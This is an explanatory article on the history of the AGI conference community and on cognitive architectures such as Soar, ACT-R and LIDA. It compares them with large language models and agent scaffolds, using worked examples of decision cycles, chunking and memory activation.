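# Cognitive architectures of the AGI conference community compared with large language models

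## The AGI conferences and the idea of a cognitive architecture

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the broad range of tasks people can, including tasks its makers did not foresee. Researchers pursuing it have met at a yearly conference since 2008. The people around that conference make up the AGI community, a much smaller group than everyone now working on AGI. Many in this community expected general intelligence to come from a cognitive architecture, which is a fixed design of memories, processes and control meant to support every task a mind performs. Large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn to predict text, achieved general capability first. Developers have since added software for memory, tools and control around those networks, so the older designs are again relevant to current AI.

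### How the community formed

The founders of AI in the 1950s and 1960s mostly wanted to build something like human general intelligence. This proved harder than they expected, and in the 1970s and 1980s most of the field turned to narrow AI, which is built for a fixed set of tasks and which people must rework before it can do others. A chess program, for example, may beat every human player but be unable to play draughts until a programmer changes it.

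The name AGI came from a search for a book title. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, two software developers, were editing a collection of papers on general-purpose AI, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too controversial and asked friends for something better. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence", as Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article, but Goertzel learned of that only years later. Voss (2002), a contributor to the book, was already using the abbreviation in August 2002 in *Essentials of general intelligence*. The paper defines general intelligence as the skills needed to learn anything, which emphasizes learning over what a system already knows. Goertzel says Springer published the collection in 2005, while Pei Wang,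 who designed the reasoning system NARS, dates it to 2006.

In the opening chapter of *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel conceded that AGI had a poor reputation, as if it were a perpetual motion machine, but replied that known physics rules out perpetual motion and not AGI. They also conceded that none of the approaches in the book had yet succeeded. They favored integrative design, which combines several AI methods instead of relying on one. But they allowed that in ten years AGI might still be hypothetical, or that somebody might have reached it by methods unrelated to any in the book.

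The contributors and their allies first gathered at a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, on 20 and 21 May 2006. *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field by Wang (2007) that he still updates, says about 40 researchers came. Wang writes that they agreed intelligence needed to be studied as a whole, but not on what AGI was or how to build it. In *Seminal Singularity and AGI events*, the blogger LaBlogga (2006) also had the impression that people at the workshop, and at a Singularity Summit the week before, were thinking in isolation without a common vocabulary, and that there was much more theory than action.

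The full conference followed in Memphis, Tennessee, from 1 to 3 March 2008. Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis, whose group developed the LIDA architecture, chaired the organising committee, and Goertzel and Wang chaired the programme committee. In the first call for papers, which Mary-Anne Williams (2007) posted under the title *CFP*, the organisers said that a project should rest on a coherent theory of intelligence as a whole, have an engineering plan for implementing that theory in a computer, and have already produced some result. They also welcomed purely theoretical papers. A press release, reposted as *taking ai to next level* (2008), announced 100 researchers, most with doctorates, and the cooperation of AAAI, the main American scientific society for AI. The AGI-08 paper list has 32 full-length papers, 9 short position statements and 9 papers from a workshop held afterwards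 on social and ethical questions about AGI.

Interest grew the next year, when the conference met in Arlington, Virginia. Goertzel, Hitzler and Hutter (2009) report in *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* that they received 67 submissions and accepted 33 as full papers and 13 as position papers. Some attendees answered a survey on when AGI would arrive. A journal started the same year. The AGI Society, a non-profit organisation, formed its first board in September 2011, according to its *Governance* page. According to the AGI Conference website, over 500 people attend each year, in person or online. The society scheduled the nineteenth meeting for San Francisco in July 2026.

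### The core AGI hypothesis

The AGI community held its own conferences even though its members could not agree on a definition or a method. Their reason for doing so was an idea that Goertzel named the "core AGI hypothesis" in 2014. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) restates it as the claim that creating and studying AI of broad scope and strong generalisation is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating and studying AI of narrower scope and weaker generalisation. Goertzel says that most of the AGI community has worked on some version of this hypothesis.

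If the hypothesis is true, better programs for chess and medical diagnosis do not add up to general intelligence, however many there are. Pennachin and Goertzel had already given the main argument for this in their opening chapter, that the best way to build a mental ability in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside a whole mind. For example, a programmer can give a stand-alone planner a tidy list of objects and permitted actions, but a planner inside a general system has to work with whatever perception and memory supply, some of it wrong, and has to stop when something more urgent comes up.

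Goertzel also observes that people apply what they have learned to new goals and circumstances, while a narrow system typically needs reprogramming after even a small change of task. This is true of much software, but it supports less than the hypothesis claims. It shows that the finished systems differ, not that gradual improvement can't turn a narrow system into a general one. Goertzel himself reports that people who came to AGI through deep learning (the training of large neural networks) tend to think that improving those networks step by step will produce AGI.

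LLMs fit the old division badly, since one model does many things that no programmer prepared it for. In 2023 Goertzel proposed replacing "narrow" with "closed-scope". He argued that an LLM's range is wide compared with any one person's but is still a subset of the tasks that people have already put on the internet, and that human intelligence is more open-ended. More recent results challenge this position. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model generated the proof and that it then used another model, GPT-6 Astra, to formalise and verify it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the AGI Society wrote. If the proof is correct,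 the model produced a solution that people had not already put on the internet. A defender of the closed-scope view could reply that the internet has plenty of examples of theorem proving, but it is then hard to say what would count against the view. The AGI Society acknowledges in the same document that there is no generally accepted test for AGI, so there is also no agreed point at which supporters of the core hypothesis would have to give it up.

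### What a cognitive architecture does

For those who accepted the hypothesis, a natural next step was to design the whole system first and then fit the abilities into it. Suppose someone asks an office robot with such a design to fetch her cup.

The request and the robot's sensor readings go into working memory, which holds the information available to the system for its current step. Working memory now contains a goal (the woman has her cup), a location (the office) and the state of the gripper (empty). It doesn't yet contain the cup's location, so the system searches its long-term stores. It finds a fact in semantic memory, the store of facts, that cups are usually in the kitchen. It also finds a record in episodic memory, the store of past events, that this woman left a blue cup in the meeting room an hour ago. The system adds both results to working memory.

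Next comes procedural memory, the store of ways of doing things. Many architectures write it as production rules: if-then rules that act when their conditions match the contents of working memory. Two of the robot's rules might be:

- IF the goal is to fetch an object, and a past event gives its last location, THEN propose going to that location.
- IF the goal is to fetch an object, and a fact gives the usual place for such objects, THEN propose going to that place.

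Both rules match, but the robot cannot drive to two rooms at once. The architecture needs a control step that picks one proposal, for instance by comparing numerical estimates of how useful each has been. If it picks the meeting room, the robot sets off. This completes one turn of the decision cycle, the loop in which a system takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out. If the camera shows the cup within reach on a later turn, a rule for grasping matches instead. If somebody has moved the cup, the kitchen proposal is still available, and the system can store the failed search as a new event.

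Very little of this machinery is specific to cups. The same loop could sort post or play a game if its stores held other facts, events and rules. An architecture is a candidate for general intelligence because its structure stays fixed while the knowledge changes. Supplying that knowledge takes a lot of work, because somebody has to write it or give the system a way of learning it. Wang sees a further difficulty in building systems this way, because the designer must decide where one mental function ends and the next begins, and then get them all to work together.

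### How a language model produces text, and what a scaffold adds

An LLM begins without separate stores for facts, events and skills. It is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Its developers cut a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then looks at the token that did come next and measures the error as

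loss = −ln *p*(actual next token | tokens so far).

Suppose the text is "she poured the coffee into a" and the next word is "cup". If the network gave "cup" a probability of 0.20, the loss is about 1.61. The program slightly adjusts all the weights to lower the loss, which would be about 1.39 at a probability of 0.25. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The weights come to reflect the fact that cups are usually in kitchens, without anyone entering it, because it helps to predict what people write.

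Developers usually add further rounds of training. In some, the network learns to imitate good answers to instructions. In others, it attempts problems, and the training program makes the attempts that score well more probable. To produce text, the finished model computes a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. This text serves roughly as the model's working memory. The weights do not change in ordinary use, so whatever the model works out in one conversation is unavailable in the next unless something outside the model saves it.

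A bare LLM asked to fetch a cup can only write about fetching cups. An agent scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around an LLM that gives it tools, memory and a loop for acting. The scaffold might send the model the request, a list of commands the robot accepts and some notes from earlier in the day. The model writes a command to drive to the meeting room. The scaffold recognises the command, runs it, adds a description of what the camera now shows and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes that the job is finished. The loop closely resembles a decision cycle, but the action comes from the network's predictions, whereas the older design chose it by matching rules and comparing proposals.

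The scaffold can greatly affect how well the same model performs. ARC-AGI-3 tests an AI in unfamiliar game-like environments where it must explore and work out the goal for itself. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning state between requests. Given the adapter's stated function, the 37-point gap mostly reflects how much worse the model does when it loses its earlier reasoning. This result comes from one model on one benchmark, and the gap would presumably be much smaller on a task that fits into a single request.

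### Who came to the conferences

The AGI community was interested in neural networks as well as cognitive architectures from the start. The first call for papers listed symbolic, connectionist (neural-network), evolutionary, robotic, mathematical and integrative work, and the programme committee was about as varied. Its members included Marcus Hutter, who had devised AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent that no computer can run exactly; Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked on neural networks; and Douglas Lenat, who led Cyc, a long effort to write down common sense by hand in formal logic.

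The papers were similarly varied. At Memphis, Sergey Pankov presented a computable approximation to AIXI, and Ronald Arkin presented a design for building ethical limits into robots capable of lethal force. Hugo de Garis and his colleagues described an "artificial brain" that they were assembling from evolved neural-network modules. The AGI-08 programme included a separate session of four talks on neural networks and brain modelling. Judging by the titles, nobody proposed training a single large network on text to see what it could do.

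Not everyone in the community favoured integrative design. Wang divides projects into those that start with an architecture and then design its modules, and those that extend one core technique. He puts Soar, ACT-R, LIDA and OpenCog in the first group. He puts his own NARS in the second, along with AIXI and, in the current version of his table, ChatGPT.

Soar and ACT-R were the oldest of these designs, and both originated outside the AGI movement. Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began Soar at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s. ACT-R grew out of the psychologist John Anderson's theories of human memory, which go back to the 1970s. Its users build a model of a task and compare its results with those of people doing the same task. They consider the model successful if it makes the same mistakes as people and takes about as long. Goertzel and Pennachin wanted a machine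 with general intelligence, and their opening chapter called ACT-R an excellent tool for modelling people on fairly narrow and simple tasks. It described Soar as a project that had once seemed to aim at human-level AGI but had since retreated to experiments in limited domains. Laird nevertheless brought a paper on extending Soar to the 2008 conference in Memphis. By then the project was adding semantic and episodic memories and new ways of learning to a system that had long kept all its permanent knowledge as production rules.

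## How Soar decides and learns

Soar fires every rule that matches the current situation, in parallel, whereas many rule-based programs pick one matching rule to act. Soar's choice is between operators, which are steps the system could take. These can be physical, such as driving forward, or internal, such as adding two numbers or searching a memory. Separate rules propose an operator, compare it with its rivals and carry it out. *Extending the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2008), a paper for the first AGI conference, explains that Soar is arranged this way so that knowledge about an operator can build up piece by piece, since a new rule can add a reason for choosing it while the other rules stay the same.

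### The decision cycle

Suppose an agent built in Soar has a 3-litre jug, a 5-litre jug, a tap and a sink, and must end up with exactly 1 litre in the small jug. Partway through, the small jug is full and the large jug holds 3 litres.

The cycle begins with input, when Soar adds new sensor readings and any memory search results to working memory. Working memory now contains the goal and each jug's capacity and contents.

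Rules then fire in waves until no more of them match. Some draw simple conclusions, such as that the small jug is full. Others propose operators, which here are filling the large jug, emptying the small jug, emptying the large jug, and pouring the small jug into the large one. Further rules can compare these proposals by creating preferences, which might rank one operator above another, mark one as the best, reject one outright or give one a number. Whatever the rules add in this phase lasts only while their conditions hold. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) gives the example of a robot with a rule that proposes moving forward when its path is clear. If an obstacle comes within range, the proposal disappears.

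Once no more rules fire, a fixed decision procedure uses the preferences to select an operator. Application rules for that operator then fire, and the changes they make to working memory remain after the rules stop matching. If the operator is a physical action, these rules also place a command in a motor buffer. In the output phase, Soar sends the command to the motors, and the cycle starts again. Laird estimates that a cycle can take at most about 50 milliseconds if an agent is to react in real time, and reports that Soar stays within this limit even with millions of items in its long-term memories.

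### When the rules do not settle the choice

If the agent has no rules for comparing the four moves, the decision procedure has no basis for choosing and reaches an impasse. Impasses also arise when the rules propose no operator, when preferences conflict, or when the agent has selected an operator but has no rules for carrying it out. For example, a robot that selects "fetch" may have to break it down into finding the object, going to it, picking it up and returning.

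Soar responds to an impasse by opening a substate, a second workspace linked to the original one. The same decision cycle runs there, with its own operators and preferences, to work out which move to choose. Rules in the substate can use everything in the original state. If the agent also has rules describing what each move does, it can simulate the moves before acting on the jugs.

The agent first simulates filling the large jug, which would leave 3 litres in the small one. It then simulates emptying the small jug, which would leave nothing in it. Finally, it simulates pouring the small jug into the large one, where only 2 litres fit, so 1 litre would stay behind. A rule matches this last outcome against the goal and adds a preference to the original state that marks pouring as best. This preference lets the decision procedure select the pour, and Soar deletes the substate.

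Soar therefore has no separate planning module. If one imagined move had not been enough, the agent could have imagined further moves from each outcome, creating new impasses and substates inside the first. Starting with empty jugs, the shortest solution takes four moves: fill the small jug, pour it into the large one, and do both again. The agent keeps reacting to the world while it deliberates. Laird describes an agent that is deciding which of several blocks to add to a tower when a person takes all but one away. Only one proposal is left, so the impasse ends and the agent acts.

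### How chunking writes a rule

Before Soar deletes a substate, it turns the agent's work there into a rule so that the work isn't lost. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) presented this process, called chunking, as a general way of learning rules from experience in pursuing goals. Whenever a substate yields a result, Soar traces back through the rules that produced the result and collects the facts they depended on.

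In the jug puzzle, the rule that preferred pouring had two facts to test, the goal of 1 litre and the imagined litre in the small jug. The goal belongs to the original state, so Soar keeps it as a condition. The imagined litre existed only in the substate, so Soar goes back another step, to the rule that calculated it. That rule used the contents of both jugs and the capacity of the large one. These facts come from the original state, and the tracing can stop. In plain English, the new rule is:

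- IF the goal is 1 litre in the small jug, and the small jug holds 3 litres, and the large jug holds 3 litres and has a capacity of 5, and pouring the small jug into the large one is a proposed operator, THEN that operator is best.

Soar immediately adds the rule to procedural memory. When the agent faces the puzzle again, other rules propose the same four moves as before, but the new rule also fires and marks pouring as best, so the agent pours without reaching an impasse. If it has learned such a rule for each choice in the four-move version, it can also solve that version without deliberating.

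The rule contains nothing from the imagined moves that failed. It also has no condition for the colour of the jugs or the capacity of the small one, because no rule along the trail used them. It would therefore work just as well if the small jug had a capacity of 4 litres and held 3. But the rule is tied to the particular amounts the agent used in its arithmetic, so it would not match if the small jug held 4 litres and the large one had room for 3, even though pouring would again leave 1 litre in the small jug.

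Chunking turns slow reasoning into fast reasoning, but it also preserves mistakes. If the agent had a wrong idea of how pouring works, the new rule would be wrong too. Laird says that a recent rewrite of chunking makes its rules correct, by which he means correct relative to the reasoning in the substate. Huffman and Laird (1995) point out in *Flexibly Instructable Agents* that this reasoning may include inductive steps, in which the agent generalises from what it has seen, and chunking then stores the generalisation. Soar does not use chunking where decisions in the substate rest on numeric preferences, because the same reasoning might produce a different result next time. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review, compares this path from impasse to stored rule with the way LLM agents work.

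### The additions of 2008

Soar had kept all its permanent knowledge as rules, which made plain facts awkward to learn. To memorise that Ann Arbor is in Michigan, an agent had to interrupt its task, deliberately force an impasse and let chunking write a rule containing the fact. It could then recover the fact only through an exact match. The semantic memory that Laird presented at Memphis stores facts directly. A rule places a partial description in a buffer, and Soar searches for the closest match and returns it with the next round of input.

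Older agents also had no general record of what had happened to them, which Laird compared to amnesia. Episodic memory keeps snapshots of working memory. An agent can use a partial description to retrieve the best-matching snapshot, then replay the ones that followed. Chunking was even less suited to storing episodes than to storing facts, because it picks out the few conditions behind one result, while an episode has to preserve the whole situation. Laird's group gave each item in working memory an activation value, based on how recently rules have used it, to help find the relevant episode.

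Reinforcement learning, which adjusts choices according to reward, dealt with a different gap. Chunking learns only from impasses, and it adds rules without ever changing old ones. An agent therefore had no way to refine a preference gradually through practice. Some rules can now give an operator a number, its expected future reward, and Soar revises that number after the operator has run. In the simplest case, with one such rule per operator, the revision is

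new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × value of next operator − old value),

where α sets the speed of learning and γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a rule values driving forward at 0.50, the drive earns no immediate reward, and the next operator has a value of 0.90. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the value of driving forward rises to 0.531. The numbers affect the choice only where other preferences leave it open. A programmer can thus forbid collisions from the start and let the robot learn by trial and error how fast to approach an object. The two kinds of learning also work together, since chunking can write a rule with an initial value that practice then tunes.

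Another difficulty is that a symbolic description such as "the box is left of the ball" omits most of the geometry. Mental imagery lets the agent construct pictures and inspect them. For example, it can find which capital letters are symmetrical about a vertical line, such as A and M, by examining their shapes. Laird reported that imagery made some spatial problems orders of magnitude faster to solve, with far fewer rules.

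Two more additions did not become standard parts of Soar. One module appraised situations, for instance by whether they were good for the agent's goals, and turned the appraisal into an internal reward, which sped up reinforcement learning. In his 2022 account, Laird places appraisal-based reward in an experimental version of Soar. The other module grouped similar perceptions into new symbols, because agents otherwise had only the categories their programmers had given them. Laird writes in the same account that Soar has no built-in way of learning perceptual categories. He had already acknowledged at Memphis that, although each addition had run with the older components, no single system yet ran all of them at once.

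### Eight thousand rules for simulated pilots

Soar's most impressive application, TacAir-Soar, came before any of these additions. Developed between 1992 and 1997, it plays military pilots in training simulations. According to *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and Nielsen, 1998), it could carry out most US missions for fixed-wing aircraft. It coordinated with people and other simulated pilots, and accepted new orders in flight. In Synthetic Theater of War 1997, a continuous 48-hour training exercise, it flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft.

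By 2022 the system had more than 8,000 rules. People had to supply its knowledge of tactics, procedures and standard military language, because chunking can only compile reasoning that an agent can already do. Laird wrote in 2022 that TacAir-Soar and a related system for helicopters were still the largest Soar systems built, 25 years after the exercise. Later systems probably stayed smaller because writing the knowledge takes so much labour and most of it is useless in other fields. Rules for intercepting an aircraft, for example, do not help a robot tidy a kitchen. Storage was not the obstacle, since Laird also reports Soar memories with millions of items.

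Laird's group later tried to replace much of this programming with teaching. Rosie, an agent they have developed since 2011, learns tasks from a person's instructions in restricted English, often from a single lesson. It has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, as well as errands and patrols for a mobile robot. But it starts with a good deal of built-in knowledge, and Laird concedes that it makes little progress without a person guiding it closely.

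In the same 2022 paper, he rated Soar on 15 capabilities that he considers important for human-like agents. He gave it "yes" on eight, "partial" on five, and "no" on a sense of self and common-sense knowledge. He wrote that after 40 years of work on Soar, it still felt as if essential elements were missing.

### Adding a language model

LLMs offered a possible source of the missing common sense. *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2022) used an LLM alongside human instruction and the agent's own planning to teach new tasks to a simulated office robot. *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the LLM and the agent each contributed when a simulated one-armed robot had to tidy a kitchen with 35 objects, put away 15 groceries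 and clear 12 objects from an office desk.

For each object the agent needed a goal, for example that a mug from the dish rack should be in the cupboard with the cupboard closed. Earlier versions of the agent got these goals from a person, but in this version GPT-3 proposed several in English. The agent simulated using each proposal to check whether it could parse the sentence, whether it could see the objects mentioned, and whether the robot could handle them. If it found that the robot could not grab the dish rack, for example, it told GPT-3 and asked for new proposals. GPT-4 then chose the most reasonable candidate. The agent planned the actions to reach that goal without the LLMs, and Soar's procedural learning stored the procedure. In some runs a person also approved or rejected each goal before the robot acted on it.

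The table shows the percentage of goal conditions that the robot achieved in each set-up.

| Set-up | Kitchen | Groceries | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with prompt templates | 52.5 | 66.7 | 35.7 |
| GPT-3 with a wider search for proposals | 50.0 | 66.7 | 21.4 |
| Wider search, GPT-4 chooses | 40.0 | 66.7 | 21.4 |
| Wider search, agent checks and requests repairs | 77.5 | 77.8 | 64.3 |
| Wider search, agent checks, GPT-4 chooses | 77.5 | 94.4 | 92.9 |
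| As above, with a person's approval | 100 | 100 | 100 |

More proposals did not help until the agent checked them. In the office, checking and repairing proposals raised the rate by 43 percentage points. Having GPT-4 choose among the checked proposals added another 29 points, though its choice had made no difference when the proposals were unchecked. In the kitchen, its choice added nothing even after checking, because the agent could not tell clean dishes from dirty ones. When the researchers supplied some context, including that dishes on the table were dirty, the kitchen rate rose to 92.5%.

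The agent could not use over 70% of GPT-3's raw proposals in the kitchen, 58% for the groceries and 85% in the office. A proposal also failed if it contained a word the agent did not know, so these figures partly reflect the agent's limited English and not just GPT-3's errors.

The user also had less to say. Reaching 100% in the kitchen took 403 words from the user with the prompt templates and 127 with the full system, mostly because the user could now answer "yes" or "no". When the user asked for the same jobs a second time, the agent completed all of them without calling an LLM. This second trial followed the runs in which a person had approved the goals, so it is evidence that Soar retained what it had learned, but not that it could apply that knowledge to a new kitchen.

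Most set-ups ran each job only once, though ten runs of the full automatic system had standard deviations of only about 2 percentage points. The models' age is a bigger reason for caution, because a current LLM would probably propose far fewer impossible goals, particularly if its prompt listed everything the robot could see and lift. The agent's checks could then help less. A stored procedure that runs without any LLM would still save time and money.

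Later projects have divided the work differently. In *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2024; journal version 2025), an LLM turns a problem described in ordinary language into a semi-formal specification, which an existing reasoning system then uses to solve the problem. In *NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an LLM writes the Soar rules, and the system tests them by running them. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) proposes a Soar agent that would consult an LLM for translation and common sense, but reports that the project had done little so far to connect the two. The 2025 and 2026 titles on Soar's *Publications* page range from metacognition to formal verification, and none suggests a repeat of the kitchen experiment with a newer model.

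*CogRec* (2025), which recommends products or other items to users, links an LLM most closely to Soar's own way of learning. When its Soar component reaches an impasse, it sends a description of the problem to an LLM, and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule. This could spare people much of the labour that TacAir-Soar required, but it also makes chunking less dependable. Soar finds a rule's conditions by tracing the rules that fired, and an LLM's answer comes with no such trace. Soar cannot determine from the answer alone which facts about the user it depended on, so the new rule may apply too widely or too narrowly. A wrong answer would also become a permanent rule unless something checked it first, as the kitchen robot's agent did with GPT-3's proposals.

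## ACT-R and LIDA as models of the human mind

ACT-R also works by matching production rules, but it was designed mainly to predict human behavior, including mistakes and delays, rather than to build AGI. *ACT-R 6.0 Tutorial* (2011) describes it as a theory of how the brain achieves human cognition, with software for modeling particular tasks.

### One rule at a time

ACT-R consists of modules that work side by side, each on one kind of information. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes a visual module that identifies objects, a manual module that controls the hands, a declarative module that retrieves facts, and a goal module that keeps track of what the person is trying to do. The modules pass information to the production rules through buffers, each of which holds a single unit of knowledge, called a chunk. The declarative module may search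 many memories in parallel, but the rules have access only to the one it returns. ACT-R's chunks are different from the rules that Soar creates by chunking.

Suppose a woman sees "3 + 4" on a screen and has to type the answer. Once the numbers are in the goal buffer, a rule matches and requests a fact about 3 plus 4. The declarative module puts "3 + 4 = 7" in its buffer. A second rule matches this fact and makes the manual module press the 7 key. Each rule takes about 50 milliseconds to select and fire. She spends the rest of her response time seeing the numbers, retrieving the fact and moving her finger.

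Soar fires every matching rule, but ACT-R fires only one per cycle, so ACT-R makes a testable prediction about doing two things at once. In an experiment by Schumacher and colleagues (1997), people took an average of 445 milliseconds to name the pitch of a tone aloud and 279 milliseconds to press a key showing an object's position. The times barely changed when people did both tasks together, rising to 456 and 283 milliseconds. An ACT-R model reproduced this result. Detecting a tone takes longer than detecting a position, so the two tasks need a rule at different moments.

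If two well-practised tasks need a rule at the same moment, ACT-R predicts a delay of up to 50 milliseconds. Hazeltine and colleagues (2002) found some interference after long practice, but argued that the worst-case delay was more likely 20 to 40 milliseconds and that there was no central bottleneck. Other researchers defended the idea of a bottleneck. Anderson and colleagues accepted that ACT-R might need direct links between modules that bypass the rules.

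### How activation predicts recall

Every fact in ACT-R has an activation, which determines how likely a person is to recall it and how quickly. The part that depends on past use is the base-level activation,

B = ln(Σ t<sup>−d</sup>),

where t is the time since each use and d, the rate of decay, is usually 0.5. Suppose someone used a door code 1, 10 and 100 seconds ago. The three uses contribute 1, 0.32 and 0.10. They add up to 1.42, so B is about 0.35. Over the next ten seconds, the newest use loses 70% of its contribution and the oldest only about 5%. New memories thus fade fast, while older ones fade slowly. The formula came from research by Anderson and Schooler (1991) on how often people need a piece of information again, given when they needed it before. Some LLM agents also favour recently used memories.

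The full activation A adds a second part for context, which is higher when the person is already thinking about related things. Activation also varies randomly from moment to moment, and recall succeeds only if it is above a threshold τ. The probability of recall and the time it takes are

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(A − τ)/s</sup>) and T = F e<sup>−A</sup>,

where s is the amount of noise, typically 0.4, and F converts activation into seconds. Suppose context adds nothing and the threshold is −1, which by a rule of thumb in ACT-R makes F about 0.13. The person then has a 97% chance of recalling the door code, in about 0.09 seconds. After ten more seconds without using it, the chance is 79% and the time 0.21 seconds. After 100 seconds, the chance is down to 31%.

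A modeller who could choose all these numbers freely could fit almost anything. The threshold and F have varied a lot between models, although Anderson and colleagues report that the two tend to vary together. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), a tutorial by an outsider, criticizes unexplained changes to parts of the theory between publications, such as changes to the decay rate.

An experiment by Pirolli and Anderson (1985) tested both parts of activation. For ten days, participants practised recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park". Each person and each place appeared in either one sentence or three. In ACT-R, a word's links to its facts weaken as the number of facts grows, so "hippie" helps less in retrieving a sentence when three sentences mention hippies. A sentence whose person and place each appear in three sentences has an activation 0.73 lower than one whose person and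 place appear nowhere else. Practice raises activation by half the logarithm of the number of repetitions, so the first sentence needs about 4.3 times as much practice to reach the same activation.

The participants did get faster with practice, and the sentences with shared words stayed slower throughout. ACT-R's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the actual recognition times. The modellers estimated two numbers from the data, F and the time for reading and pressing the key, but neither affects the correlation. This is good evidence for the formulas, though the correlation is less striking than it may seem, because any curve that fell steeply at first and then levelled off would correlate well with the effect of practice. A wrong formula would be less likely to match the lasting delay from shared words by chance.

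ACT-R also includes claims about the brain. For example, it associates the goal buffer with part of the prefrontal cortex. In brain scans of people solving a puzzle, that region responded to the number of subgoals they had to set, but so did two others. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the brain may keep track of goals in several places.

### How ACT-R learns which rule to use

When several rules match, ACT-R fires the one with the highest utility, again with some random noise. In the 2004 version, utility was U = PG − C, where P is the estimated probability that the rule leads to the goal, G is the value of the goal and C is the expected cost, usually in time. ACT-R learned P by counting successes and failures. *Introduction to ACT R*, a university course page, gives the current rule. When a reward R arrives, ACT-R updates every rule that fired recently:

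new U = U + a(R − Δt − U),

where a is the speed of learning and Δt is the time since the rule fired.

Suppose a child has two rules for adding small numbers, one for recalling the answer and one for counting, and both start with a utility of 4. Each leads to a reward of 10, but recalling takes 2 seconds and counting takes 5. With a learning rate of a = 0.2, one success with each rule raises the utility of recalling to 4.8 and that of counting to 4.2. With a typical amount of noise, the child would then choose recalling about 77% of the time. Soar's formula passes value back from one operator to the one before, whereas ACT-R credits all the recent rules directly and deducts the delay. According to the course page, no strong theory or evidence favours any particular formula for learning utilities, so this part of ACT-R has less support than its account of memory.

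### LIDA and the competition for attention

The main bottleneck in LIDA, Stan Franklin's architecture, is attention. LIDA implements global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 to explain consciousness. According to Baars, the mind contains many specialised processes that work unconsciously and in parallel. They compete for a shared workspace, and the winner's information becomes available to all of them. A new problem can therefore reach a process that can handle it, even if nothing in the system identified that process beforehand.

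LIDA's cycle begins with perception, which turns sensor data into recognised objects and events. These enter working memory and call up related facts and past episodes. Small programs called attention codelets search this material, each for a particular kind of content, such as a danger or an unexpected change. A codelet that finds a match gathers it and related information into a coalition. The coalitions compete, and LIDA broadcasts the contents of the most active one to all its modules. LIDA then selects an action from those in procedural memory that suit the broadcast. *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle* (Madl, Baars and Franklin, 2011) estimates that a cycle takes 260 to 390 milliseconds in people.

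LIDA's predecessor, IDA, did the work of US Navy personnel specialists called detailers. The Navy has to find sailors a new post at the end of each tour of duty, and it employed detailers to negotiate with them. Franklin's group designed IDA to do this by email.

Suppose a sailor writes that his tour ends in June and that he wants to go to Norfolk. IDA's perception codelets pick out his name, his identification number and the request. This information wins the competition, and the broadcast reaches the codelets that can look up his personnel record. In a later cycle, an attention codelet finds that June is close and he has no new post. Broadcasting this information starts a search of the Navy's list of open jobs. IDA scores each job by how well it fits the sailor's wishes and the Navy's requirements, such as training and moving costs.

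IDA then chooses a job using a method based on the psychologist William James's account of voluntary decisions. One codelet proposes a job in Norfolk. Another may object that the sailor would arrive too late, and if the objection wins attention, a third codelet can propose San Diego instead. IDA adopts a proposal once it has gone long enough without an objection. It then emails the offer to the sailor, who can accept it or ask for something else.

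IDA was narrow AI because its programmers wrote its codelets for assigning sailors. It also could not learn. Franklin's group added learning to make LIDA, which is what the L stands for. LIDA's broadcast drives learning as well as action, so the agent learns mostly from what it attends to. Franklin called IDA "functionally" conscious because it had such a broadcast, but did not claim that it had experiences. Researchers have tested LIDA much less than ACT-R as a theory of the human mind. Madl and colleagues built LIDA agents that simulated two laboratory tasks, including a simple reaction-time test, but no part of LIDA has a record comparable to that of ACT-R's memory formula.

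### The common model of cognition

By the 2010s, several architectures had become more alike. Soar had added a memory for facts and learning from reward, both of which ACT-R already had. Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom (2017) set out what they thought the field agreed on in *A Standard Model of the Mind*, starting from Soar, ACT-R and Rosenbloom's newer architecture, Sigma. Researchers later renamed the standard model the common model of cognition.

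The model's five main parts are perception, motor control, working memory, a long-term memory for facts and a long-term memory for procedures. Working memory connects the others. The parts work in parallel, but the system selects only one action per cycle, which lasts about 50 milliseconds in people. As in Soar, planning arises from many such cycles. The long-term memories contain symbols with numbers attached, such as ACT-R's activations, and the system learns all their contents gradually as it acts.

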